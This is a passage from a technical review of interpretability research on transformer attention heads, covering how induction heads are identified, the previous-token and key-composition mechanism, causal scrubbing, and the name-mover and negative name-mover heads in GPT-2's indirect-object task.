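Most other studies use the raw induction score. Chen and colleagues put the noise floor at about 0.1 and treat an induction head as formed once its score reaches 0.4 to 0.5. Their sequences are so short that attention spread evenly across the tokens would give each one a weight of roughly 0.03 to 0.11, which probably explains part of the floor.

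Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, look for an elbow, the place where the scores stop falling steeply. They sort the heads by score, draw a straight line between the first and last points of the resulting curve, and find the rank at which the curve is farthest from the line. They combine this with two fixed scores, and the number of heads they keep is

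$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\, K_{0.1}),\; K_{0.3}\big)$$

where $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose 35 heads score above 0.1 and 20 score above 0.3. If the elbow is at rank 40, they keep 35 heads, and if it is at rank 15, they keep 20.

| Study | Random test sequence | How it selects induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | 256 tokens with one repeated token | selectivity of at least 50 |
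| Chen and colleagues | 8 to 20 tokens, shown twice | score of 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 50 tokens, shown twice | elbow, adjusted by scores of 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Doan and colleagues | 50 tokens, shown four times | top 3% of heads |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 tokens, shown twice | highest-ranked heads, from 1 up to 300 |

A rule based on rank, such as taking the top 3% of heads, always selects some, even in a model that has no induction heads. Ordinary one-layer models are an example. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never form in them, because a head needs information from an earlier layer to identify what came before each token.

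Fixed scores have the opposite problem, because the same number can mean different things in different studies. Bajaj and colleagues report that heads in the base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.54 on average and that most were close to the average, so nearly all of them would pass a cut-off of 0.3. Li and colleagues never kept more than 61 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B, so at most 61 scored above 0.3. Differences between the models seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, so comparing scores within a study is safer than comparing them between studies.

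### Whether attention is enough

These scores measure only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to. Without this requirement, a head that attended to the right token but lowered its logit would count as an induction head.

One way to measure copying is to calculate how much the head's output adds directly to the logit of the correct next token. Chen and colleagues do this by adding up

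$$h_i \cdot u_{y_i}$$

over the positions where the current token has appeared before. Here $h_i$ is the head's output, $y_i$ is the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and $u_{y_i}$ is that token's unembedding vector. In the worked example, $y_5$ is B, so the first term is the amount that the head adds to the logit of B.

Doan and colleagues argue that the attention score is enough to identify induction heads. They cite an earlier study in which researchers removed heads starting with the worst copiers, and the model's total copying ability fell almost linearly from the first removals. This suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so a copying score would do little to distinguish induction heads from others.

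That is a good reason not to search for induction heads by copying alone. But copying may still be relevant for heads with high attention scores, since a few of them might lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. When Doan and colleagues disabled three or more of the highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's recall in recognising patterns of repeated letters fell by at least 75%. This shows that the heads they selected matter as a group, but it doesn't show what each head writes.

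Chen and colleagues use the attention score to find induction heads and track their development, but they use the contribution to logits to trace which training texts produced a head, because it reflects both where the head attends and what it writes. For previous-token heads they use attention alone, because they consider the mechanism to be mainly about where the head attends. They retrained four small Pythia models without the texts that had most increased an induction head's contribution to the logits. The head's attention score then rose later or more slowly, while leaving out the same number of random texts had almost no effect. Attending and writing therefore seem to develop together in models of up to 160 million parameters.

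They can still come apart in a finished model. Olsson and colleagues give both scores for three heads in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Prefix-matching (induction) score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head is hard to classify because its attention pattern matches that of an induction head better than the literal copying head's does, but its copying barely qualifies. Olsson and colleagues count it as an induction head because it raises the logits of the right tokens on repeated random text, if only weakly.

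Olsson and colleagues also showed this head the same passage in English, French and German. As the model read the later versions, the head's attention moved through the earlier ones, landing on the word whose translation should come next and jumping around where the word order differed. The head did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, though it helped overall. They suspect that later layers need to process its output further, which is plausible for a head in layer 7 of 40. If so, its copying score is low because that score measures only direct effects on the logits. Neither score distinguishes a head that does not promote the token from one that promotes it through later layers.

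Tests on random tokens can also miss part of what a head does. The pattern-matching head's score of 0.94 on random tokens shows that it can match identical tokens, but not that it can also match categories. Olsson and colleagues gave it lines such as "January bird" and "grey bird", each followed by a colon and a number that depended on the kinds of words in the line. At the colon, the head attended mainly to earlier lines of the same kind, so on "January bird" it attended to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

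Heads that score well on random tokens also seem to matter on ordinary text. In OLMoE 1B-7B, Xu removed the four induction heads and measured accuracy on web text at places where the next word had already appeared. Removing them changed accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

### Predicting induction heads from weights alone

All of these methods require running the model. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tries to predict which heads are induction heads without running it at all. The method applies to models that rotate queries and keys according to their position. In these models, one matrix determines how a head scores a pair of tokens, and it changes with the distance $\Delta$ between them. Write $G(\Delta)$ for this matrix and $G(0)$ for its value without any rotation. Bento measures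 how much the matrix changes with distance:

$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{\lVert G(\Delta) - G(0)\rVert^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta = 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

The double bars stand for the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If $\rho$ is zero, the distances in the calculation don't affect the head's attention scores on any text. Induction heads should have a low $\rho$ because they need to find a matching token wherever it is.

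| Model | Rank correlation between $\rho$ and induction score | Where the ten best induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The correlations are strong for a score computed without any text, but they do not identify individual heads. In Mistral-7B, finding the ten best induction heads would mean searching about 300 of the 1,024 heads. Bento concludes that a low $\rho$ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. A duplicate-token head also needs to match tokens at any distance, so it probably has a low $\rho$ too. Since $\rho$ depends only on the query and key weights, it cannot show whether a head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

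## Finding what produces the pattern: previous-token and induction heads

More than one mechanism could produce the diagonal stripe that gives a head a high induction score, so the score does not show how the head finds the token it attends to. To find the mechanism, researchers have to trace the attention pattern back to the queries and keys that produce it, and then to the earlier heads that supplied the information in them.

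### Why one layer is not enough

The texts A B C D A and C B A D A differ only in that the first A and the C have swapped places. At the final A, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the earlier A, which is B in the first text and D in the second.

No head in the first layer can do both. The vectors that reach it contain only the identity of each token and, in some models, its position. B is at position 2 and D is at position 4 in both texts, and the current token is A in both. The scores for B and D are therefore the same in both texts, and so is the ratio between their attention weights:

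$$\frac{a_{5,2}}{a_{5,4}} = e^{\,s_{5,2}-s_{5,4}}$$

If the head prefers B in the first text, it also prefers B in the second. The texts differ in which token comes before B and which comes before D, but positions 2 and 4 don't contain that information yet. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) also explain that two layers are needed because B and the second A initially share no information.

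One-layer models also copy earlier tokens, but by a cruder method than induction. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the logits of the tokens they attended to. These heads attended to tokens that could plausibly come next, based on associations stored in the weights. Their closest approximation to induction relied on a quirk of tokenisation. "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predicted "alph". This works only for words whose fragments the model has learned to connect, whereas induction works for any pair of tokens.

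### How two heads do it

The usual solution is key composition, in which an earlier head changes the keys of a later one. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out what each head reads and writes. Write $t_A$ for the vector of token A and $p_2$ for the vector that marks position 2. In the text A B C D A, the steps are:

1. At position 2, a previous-token head forms a query from $p_2$. The key that matches best is the one from $p_1$, so the head attends to position 1.
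2. The head's OV circuit writes a transformed copy of $t_A$ into the residual stream at position 2. If $R$ is the product of its value and output matrices, the stream there becomes $x_2 = t_B + p_2 + t_A R$.
3. At position 5, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from $t_A$. Its key matrix reads the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is position 2.
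4. The induction head's OV circuit reads $t_B$ from position 2 and writes a vector that raises the logit of B.

The previous-token head does the same at every position, so that each token carries a record of the one before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | A | B | C | D | A |
| Record at that position | none | after A | after B | after C | after D |
| Second text | C | B | A | D | A |
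| Record at that position | none | after C | after B | after A | after D |

The induction head attends to the token that carries the record "after A", which is B in the first text and D in the second. When the current token had not occurred before, no record matched, and the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to the first token, as an attention sink, and did nothing.

The induction head attends to B because the token before it is A, and then copies B. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) note in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* that a perfect previous-token head has the same effect as shifting all of the next layer's keys by one position.

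Muşat and colleagues read the whole mechanism from the weights of a very small transformer, which had two layers with one head each. Its task was to give an item's label after seeing a list of items and labels. Because there were only 32 possible tokens and 32 positions, they could compute the attention score for every combination. In the first layer, scores were large between each position and the one before it. In the second, they were large between a token and a copy of the same token that the first layer had retrieved.

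The team also studied a simplified version of this model and proved that, if its weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways. Only three of these changes grew large. One made labels attend to the item before them, one made the final item attend to the label whose record of the preceding item matched it, and one output that label. When the team allowed training to make only those three changes, the mechanism emerged in almost the same way and slightly sooner, so these three changes are enough to form an induction head, at least on a task this simple.

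Gonon and colleagues reached a similar result with random vectors in place of words. The last vector in each sequence resembled one earlier vector, and the model had to output the vector that came after that earlier one. They tried transformers with between 2 and 32 layers. Those that solved the task developed both kinds of head, with the previous-token heads always in an earlier layer.

### Evidence from the weights of a language model

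A model has few ways to solve these tasks other than induction. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found the same mechanism in a two-layer model they trained on ordinary text. The model had no MLPs, so heads in the second layer could receive information only from the original tokens and the heads in the first layer.

A first-layer head can affect a second-layer head through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues measured all three effects from the weights alone. As before, let $R$ be the product of the first-layer head's value and output matrices. Let $R'$ be the same product for the second-layer head, and let $S = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ be the matrix the second-layer head uses to score pairs of positions.

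| Kind of composition | What the earlier head affects | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Query | what the later head matches against the keys | $\lVert RS\rVert \,/\, (\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert S\rVert)$ |
| Key | which positions match the later head's query | $\lVert SR^{\top}\rVert \,/\, (\lVert S\rVert\,\lVert R\rVert)$ |
| Value | what the later head copies from a position | $\lVert RR'\rVert \,/\, (\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert R'\rVert)$ |

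If the earlier head writes into dimensions of the residual stream that the later head does not read from, the product of the two matrices is close to zero. Even random matrices overlap a little, so the researchers subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shape.

They first reported that the only substantial composition was key composition between several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads, and a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. They later found that a bug had made the software multiply the matrices in the wrong order, which happened to pick out just the kind of composition that induction needs and hide other kinds. The corrected results still show the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism in this model was somewhat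 more complicated than the four steps above.

A high composition score shows that one head reads what another wrote, but not what it does with it. A head that avoided every token with the record "after A" could score just as highly. To rule this out, Elhage and colleagues examined the part of the attention score that depends on the previous-token head. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt d$, it is

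$$t_i\, S R^{\top}\, t_{j-1}^{\top}$$

where $t_i$ is the vector of the current token and $t_{j-1}$ is the vector of the token before the attended position. In an induction head, this matching term should be large when the two tokens are the same.

Calculating the term for every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of about 50,000 gives a table with 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues summarised this table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector here represents a combination of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means the combination matches itself. A similar table for the OV circuit lists how attention to each token changes the logit of every token. In that table, a positive eigenvalue means a combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues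 as negative ones.

The induction heads were all at the positive extreme on both measures. This is good evidence because the researchers had selected these heads for the size of their key composition, which doesn't indicate whether the matching term is positive and doesn't involve the OV circuit.

However, positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens and the OV table has the rows (5, −3) and (2, −1). Its eigenvalues are about 3.7 and 0.3, but attention to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is 4 here, so positive eigenvalues show only that the head copies on average.

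Elhage and colleagues also checked whether the model relied on value composition. They froze the attention patterns and removed every contribution that had passed through the OV circuit of one head and then another. This made little difference to the model's predictions, so the first layer influenced the second mainly by changing where the second layer's heads attended.

Gradients can easily miss this kind of dependence. When an induction head puts nearly all of its attention on one token, a small change in that token's key hardly alters the attention weights. A gradient-based method would then assign little importance to the token before the attended one, even though the head's attention pattern depends on that earlier token.

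### A different mechanism with the same pattern

Query composition can produce the same attention pattern from different information. In the text A B C D A, a duplicate-token head at position 5 attends to the earlier A and copies its position, $p_1$, into the residual stream at position 5. An induction head then forms a query from $p_1$ that matches the key at the next position, $p_2$, so it attends to B and copies it, as before.

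The induction head has to turn one position into the next, and a single matrix can do this for all positions if the position vectors have a suitable form. Many models use waves, or learn something close to them. For a wave of frequency $\omega$, part of the position vector is

$$p_j = (\cos \omega j,\; \sin \omega j)$$

and rotating it by the angle $\omega$ gives $p_{j+1}$, whatever $j$ is. Elhage and colleagues call operations of this kind pointer arithmetic, because the position serves as an address.

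For this mechanism to work, a head must copy a position from one place to another, so positions must be in the residual stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained don't put them there, because they add position vectors only when computing queries and keys. Models that rotate queries and keys, such as Llama, Pythia and OLMo, don't put positions in the stream either, so an earlier layer would have to reconstruct them for this kind of query composition to work. GPT-2 does add position vectors to the stream, so both mechanisms are possible there.

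The induction head's attention pattern cannot distinguish them, but patching its queries and keys separately can. The two texts from the start of this section are well suited to the test. A researcher would run the model on A B C D A and replace either the induction head's keys or its query with those from C B A D A:

| Replacement | If the head relies on key composition | If the head relies on query composition |
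|---|---|---|
| Keys from C B A D A | attention moves from B to D | attention stays on B |
| Query from C B A D A | attention stays on B | attention moves from B to D |

With key composition, the keys contain the records "after A" and "after C", and the query is A in both texts. With query composition, the keys at positions 2 and 4 contain the same positions in both texts, but the query changes because the earlier A has moved from position 1 to position 3. If each replacement moved some of the attention, the head would be using both mechanisms.

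Ji-An and colleagues show that query composition closely resembles an established model of human memory. In that model, a word brings back the context in which a person met it, and the context then brings back the words that came next. When people recall a list in any order they like, they tend to move from one word to a nearby one, and more often forwards than backwards. The attention scores of induction heads in GPT-2 small show the same two tendencies. But key composition would also produce this behaviour, so the similarity does not show that GPT-2 small uses query composition.

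### Restoring the attention pattern or the values

Another way to find out how an earlier head contributes is to remove it while restoring part of what it affects. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each example showed two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same kind as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label, which it could not memorise because labels changed at random from one example to the next. It answered correctly 99.99% of the time.

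In a pattern-preserving ablation, the researchers first ran the model normally and saved the second layer's attention patterns. They then ran it again with the saved patterns inserted and the outputs of some first-layer heads set to zero. Because the second-layer heads still attended to the same positions, and the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output was negligible, any loss of accuracy had to come from a change in what the second-layer heads copied. In a value-preserving ablation, they restored the second layer's value vectors instead and let its attention patterns change.

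A pattern-preserving ablation cannot detect a previous-token head. The head contributes to induction only by changing where a later head attends, and inserting the later head's saved pattern restores that contribution. Olsson and colleagues used this kind of ablation in their study of induction heads, so a small effect in their results is not evidence that a head is unimportant.

Three first-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' model attended to the previous token. The results for these heads and for the other five were almost opposite:

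| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads affected where the second layer attended, and the other heads affected what it copied. So this model relied heavily on value composition, unlike the one that Elhage and colleagues studied. The difference may come from the task, since this model learned to match images with labels and theirs learned to predict text.

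Guessing between the two labels in the example would give 50% accuracy, so the model could still find the right label fairly often without its previous-token heads. With patterns restored, accuracy was 55% after removing all eight heads, higher than after removing only five. Perhaps the previous-token heads' output disrupts the second layer's values when nothing else accompanies it. Whatever the reason, the drop in accuracy after zero ablation is a poor measure of how much a head contributes.

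The circuit also involved more than a single pair of heads. Any one of the three previous-token heads was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance, so removing them one at a time would have underestimated their effect. Neither ablation can separate key composition from query composition, because both kinds of composition act through the attention pattern.

### How much the simple account leaves out

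The evidence so far shows that previous-token heads matter for induction heads, but not that the four steps describe everything an induction head uses. In a note added to their paper in 2023, Elhage and colleagues mention a stricter test, causal scrubbing. Researchers write down which information a mechanism should depend on, then replace all the other information with values from an unrelated text. If their hypothesis is complete, the model should predict as well as before.

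Researchers applied causal scrubbing to a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, trained on web text. Two of its second-layer heads were induction heads. They measured the model's loss, which is lower when it gives more probability to the actual next token, at places where induction was likely to help. The loss was normally 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text, so the heads lowered the loss by 0.053. The researchers then tested how much of this reduction each hypothesis could recover.

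The simple hypothesis had three parts. An induction head's queries and values depend only on the original token vectors, and its keys depend only on what the previous-token head copied from exactly one position back. The parts recovered 51%, 90% and 79% of the difference when the researchers tested them separately, but only 35% together. They then broadened the hypothesis step by step:

| What the hypothesis includes | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
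|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average effects of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Exceptions in the previous-token head's attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The second row reflects that most first-layer heads put some attention on the current token. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and an induction head seems to rely on the changed version. In the simple account, the head received the original token vector, which is not quite what its weights had adapted to.

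The third row allows for matches longer than one token. This model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At a later "urs", an earlier "ley" is a better candidate if it followed both "D" and "urs" than if it followed only "urs". The corrected results from Elhage and colleagues are consistent with this, since two of their induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

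The fourth row concerns three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them also attended to all the earlier occurrences of "Democratic". The copies all have the same token vector at this depth, so the head writes nearly what it would if it attended only to the current token, even though its pattern looks complicated. Once the researchers treated these heads as attending only to the current token, they recovered almost all of what the queries contribute.

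The last row accounts for cases where the previous-token head did not attend only to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head partly skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an" it tended to attend two tokens back, and at a full stop it attended more to the full stop itself. Adding a short list of these exceptions raised the total to 89%. Leaving the previous-token head and the three copy-attending heads unchanged recovered 91%, so a better list would probably not have added much.

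The 35% combines three separate errors, so it does not by itself refute the standard account. In every row, the joint figure is close to the product of the other three (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36), as expected if the errors were roughly independent. The claim about previous-token heads and keys did fairly well, at 79%. The simple account failed mainly on the queries, which are usually described as just "the current token". These figures apply only to the places chosen for the test, and the hypotheses recovered less on text in general.

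### Removing previous-token heads from larger models

The evidence is less detailed for models with a billion parameters or more. Xu removed the previous-token heads from three such models and measured how well they still copied on the induction test described earlier, which has a single repeated token. Xu counted a head as a previous-token head if its strongest pattern was attention to the previous token, with a selectivity of at least 100.

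| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

If induction heads depend on previous-token heads, removing the previous-token heads should stop the copying. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing them reduced accuracy to zero, while removing random heads did not reduce it at all. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused much of the same drop, so the effect there is less specific to previous-token heads.

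The starting accuracy was low, as in Xu's other removals. Xu used 2,000 sequences, so 4.05% is 81 correct answers and 1.00% is 20. Even 20 is far more than guessing among thousands of tokens would give.

The control figures are a bigger problem. For all three models, they are identical to the control figures in Xu's experiment on removing induction heads, which removed only three or four heads per model. Controls matched to eight or nine heads would be very unlikely to give the same results to two decimal places, so Xu probably reused the earlier ones. The effects of random removals can also vary widely in Pythia 1B. In a related check with eleven heads, nine different random choices left accuracy between 0.65% and 36%, and Xu could not explain why some of them improved it so much. Still, none of them reduced accuracy to zero, which gives some support to the result in the table.

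Xu measured only the models' answers after the removal, not where the induction heads attended, so the experiment does not directly show that the induction heads' keys had changed. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, some heads were both previous-token and induction heads, so removing the previous-token heads also removed some of the induction heads. Pythia 1B had no such overlap, so it is the clearest case of the three.

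Removing previous-token heads one at a time can make them look unimportant. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, which answered 16.1% of the sequences correctly, Xu found that removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by between 5 and 10 percentage points, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1. This is to be expected if several previous-token heads supply the same information, as in Singh and colleagues' model.

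A strong previous-token pattern does not guarantee that a head supplies this information. The most selective previous-token head in OLMo 1B is in layer 11, counting from zero. The two heads that account for nearly all of the model's induction are in layers 2 and 4, too early to use that head's output.

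## Checking what a head writes: name-mover heads and their opposites

Tracing a head's queries and keys back to earlier heads can explain where it attends, but not what it does with the token it attends to. In GPT-2 small, two groups of heads attend to the same names in the same sentences, but one group raises the name's logit while the other lowers it. Wang and colleagues found both groups while working out how the model chooses the word that follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

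### The task

In this task, indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence names two people and then repeats one name as the giver, so the missing word is the other name. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, a list of 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. The repeated name came first in half of the template versions and second in the rest.

The model's score was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences the mean was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The right name's average probability was only 49%, because a sentence like this can also continue with "the" or "his", which the logit difference ignores.

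To make that choice, it is enough to list the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find out whether GPT-2 small does something like this.

### Which heads act on the answer

They started with path patching, using the logits as the target. Heads have two numbers, the layer and the head within it, both counted from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. To test 9.9 on the sentence about Mary and John:

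1. Run the model on a sentence with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Mark gave a drink to". Save the output of 9.9 at the last token.
2. Run the model on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again, with the output of 9.9 from step 1 and the output of every other head from step 2. The MLPs recalculate as usual.
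4. Compare the logit difference with its value in step 2.

Step 3 holds all the other heads fixed, so any effect on the answer must come from 9.9 directly or through the MLPs that follow it. The sentence with three names has no repeated name and no right answer, so the substitution removes whatever 9.9 was contributing to the choice between Mary and John.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, so these heads help the model give the right answer. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 sharply increased it, so these two hinder it.

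### From attending to copying

At the last token, the three helpful heads, which Wang and colleagues called name-mover heads, gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. This supports the idea that the heads find the right name, but not that they copy it to the output. A head could also help the right answer by lowering the logit of "John".

They tested the second half in two ways. First, they took 500 sentences and compared the attention a head paid to each name with how much its output raised that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81. Some correlation is almost guaranteed, since a token's contribution to a logit is its attention weight times $v\cdot u$. But a strong positive correlation is informative because it requires $v\cdot u$ to be positive for most names and fairly similar across them, as one would expect of a head that copies names in general.

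The second test, the copy score, ignores the attention pattern altogether and asks what a head would write if it gave a name all of its attention. Let $r_n$ be the residual stream at a name $n$ just after the first MLP. The head's value and output matrices turn $r_n$ into an output, and the model's final rescaling, written LN, and the unembedding vectors turn that output into a logit for every word $w$ in the vocabulary:

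$$z_w = \mathrm{LN}(r_n W_V W_O)\cdot u_w$$

The name passes if its logit $z_n$ is among the five highest. The copy score is the percentage of names that pass, over 1,000 samples. For the negative copy score, the researchers reversed the sign of the head's output before ranking the words, so a name passes if its logit is among the five that the head lowers most.

The table works through the name "Mary" for two heads, with invented logits for six of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

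| Token | Head that copies | Head that does the opposite | Same head, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 9.0 | −8.5 | 8.5 |
| Marie | 6.2 | −5.9 | 5.9 |
| Maria | 5.8 | −5.1 | 5.1 |
| Anna | 4.0 | −3.8 | 3.8 |
| store | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| went | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

If no other token scores higher, "Mary" ranks first for the copying head and counts towards its copy score. "Mary" ranks last for the second head and so fails the ordinary test, but it ranks first when the sign is reversed.

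All three name movers had copy scores above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The average head is a better baseline than chance, because a random token would land in the top five only about once in 10,000 tries.

The copy score is also limited because it uses the residual stream just after the first MLP, whereas a head in layer 9 or 10 reads a stream to which many other components have since added. The correlation avoids this problem by using what the heads actually wrote while processing the sentences. However, it provides little information about names outside those sentences or about heads that never attend much to the names, so the copy score is useful in those cases.

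### The same attention, the opposite effect

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the names, including the right one, but their outputs point away from whichever name they attend to. Their negative copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name-mover heads and wrote that these heads shared all the properties of the name movers except the direction in which they write.

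Attention patterns alone could not have separated the two groups. Heat maps for 10.7 and 9.9 would look much the same, dark at "Mary", and either would seem to be good evidence that the head helps the model say "Mary". Anyone who grouped heads by how much they attend to the correct name would have put all five together and been wrong about the effect of two. Path patching separated them by showing that one group helps and the other harms, but explaining the harm required testing what the heads write.

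The difference extends beyond names. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, most of the name movers raised the logit of the next token, and the negative heads lowered it.

Negative name movers push against the model's correct answers. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Later work on one of them, head 10.7, explained its behaviour more fully as copy suppression. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, changed groups of heads in combination and tried to predict the outcome. Of the three pairings tested, the interaction between name movers and negative name movers mattered most for the predictions, so adding up each group's separate effect gives the wrong total. When researchers remove the name movers, other heads can take over from them.

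### Why the name movers attend to Mary

A head that copies whatever name it attends to helps with this task only if something directs it to the right name. Wang and colleagues looked for what directs the name movers in those heads' queries. They reasoned that the keys at "Mary" could hold little information about the task, because "Mary" appears before any name has repeated.

Path patching can also find the earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries, with one more run. The researchers changed an earlier head's output, let the change affect only the name movers' queries, saved those queries, and inserted them into a fresh run on the original sentence. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 turned out to matter. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so in an ordinary run these heads steer the name movers away from the repeated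 name. Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause.

At the last token, the S-inhibition heads gave the second "John" an average of 0.51 of their attention. They could pass on two signals from there. The token signal, as Wang and colleagues call it, is the identity of the repeated name (avoid "John"). The position signal is where that name first occurred (avoid the second name in the list). Both lead to the same result in an ordinary sentence, so the researchers built sentences in which the two signals conflict. They ran the model on one of these, saved the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into a run on the original sentence.

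| Names in the sentence that supplies the outputs | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | −3.16 |

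(The names are illustrations; the figures are averages over many sentences.) In the third and fourth rows the signals disagree, and each time the position signal wins. With both signals reversed, the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally prefers the right one. A simple sum fits all six results fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. The token signal $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the name to avoid is the original, an unrelated one or the reverse. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. This difference isn't visible in the attention pattern, which only shows the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "John".

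### Induction heads that report a position

The two "John"s are at different token positions, so an earlier head must have moved information about the first to the second. Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified four main heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John", as induction heads do.

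Wang and colleagues checked these labels on repeated random tokens. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three with the highest duplicate-token scores, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores. The induction heads also raised the logit of the next token in the repeated sequence. Wang and colleagues traced the induction heads' keys to two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which had the two highest previous-token scores in the model. Patching the induction heads' queries had no significant effect. On these sentences, GPT-2's induction heads seem to rely on key composition, even though the model has the position information it would need for induction by query composition.

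In the example, an induction head at the second "John" would normally help to predict "went", the word that followed the first "John", which doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads take a position from the induction head's output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs that carried the wrong position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept the position, it fell less than 8% as much. A reader who knew only that the induction heads have the right attention pattern and copy on random text would misdescribe their job in this task.

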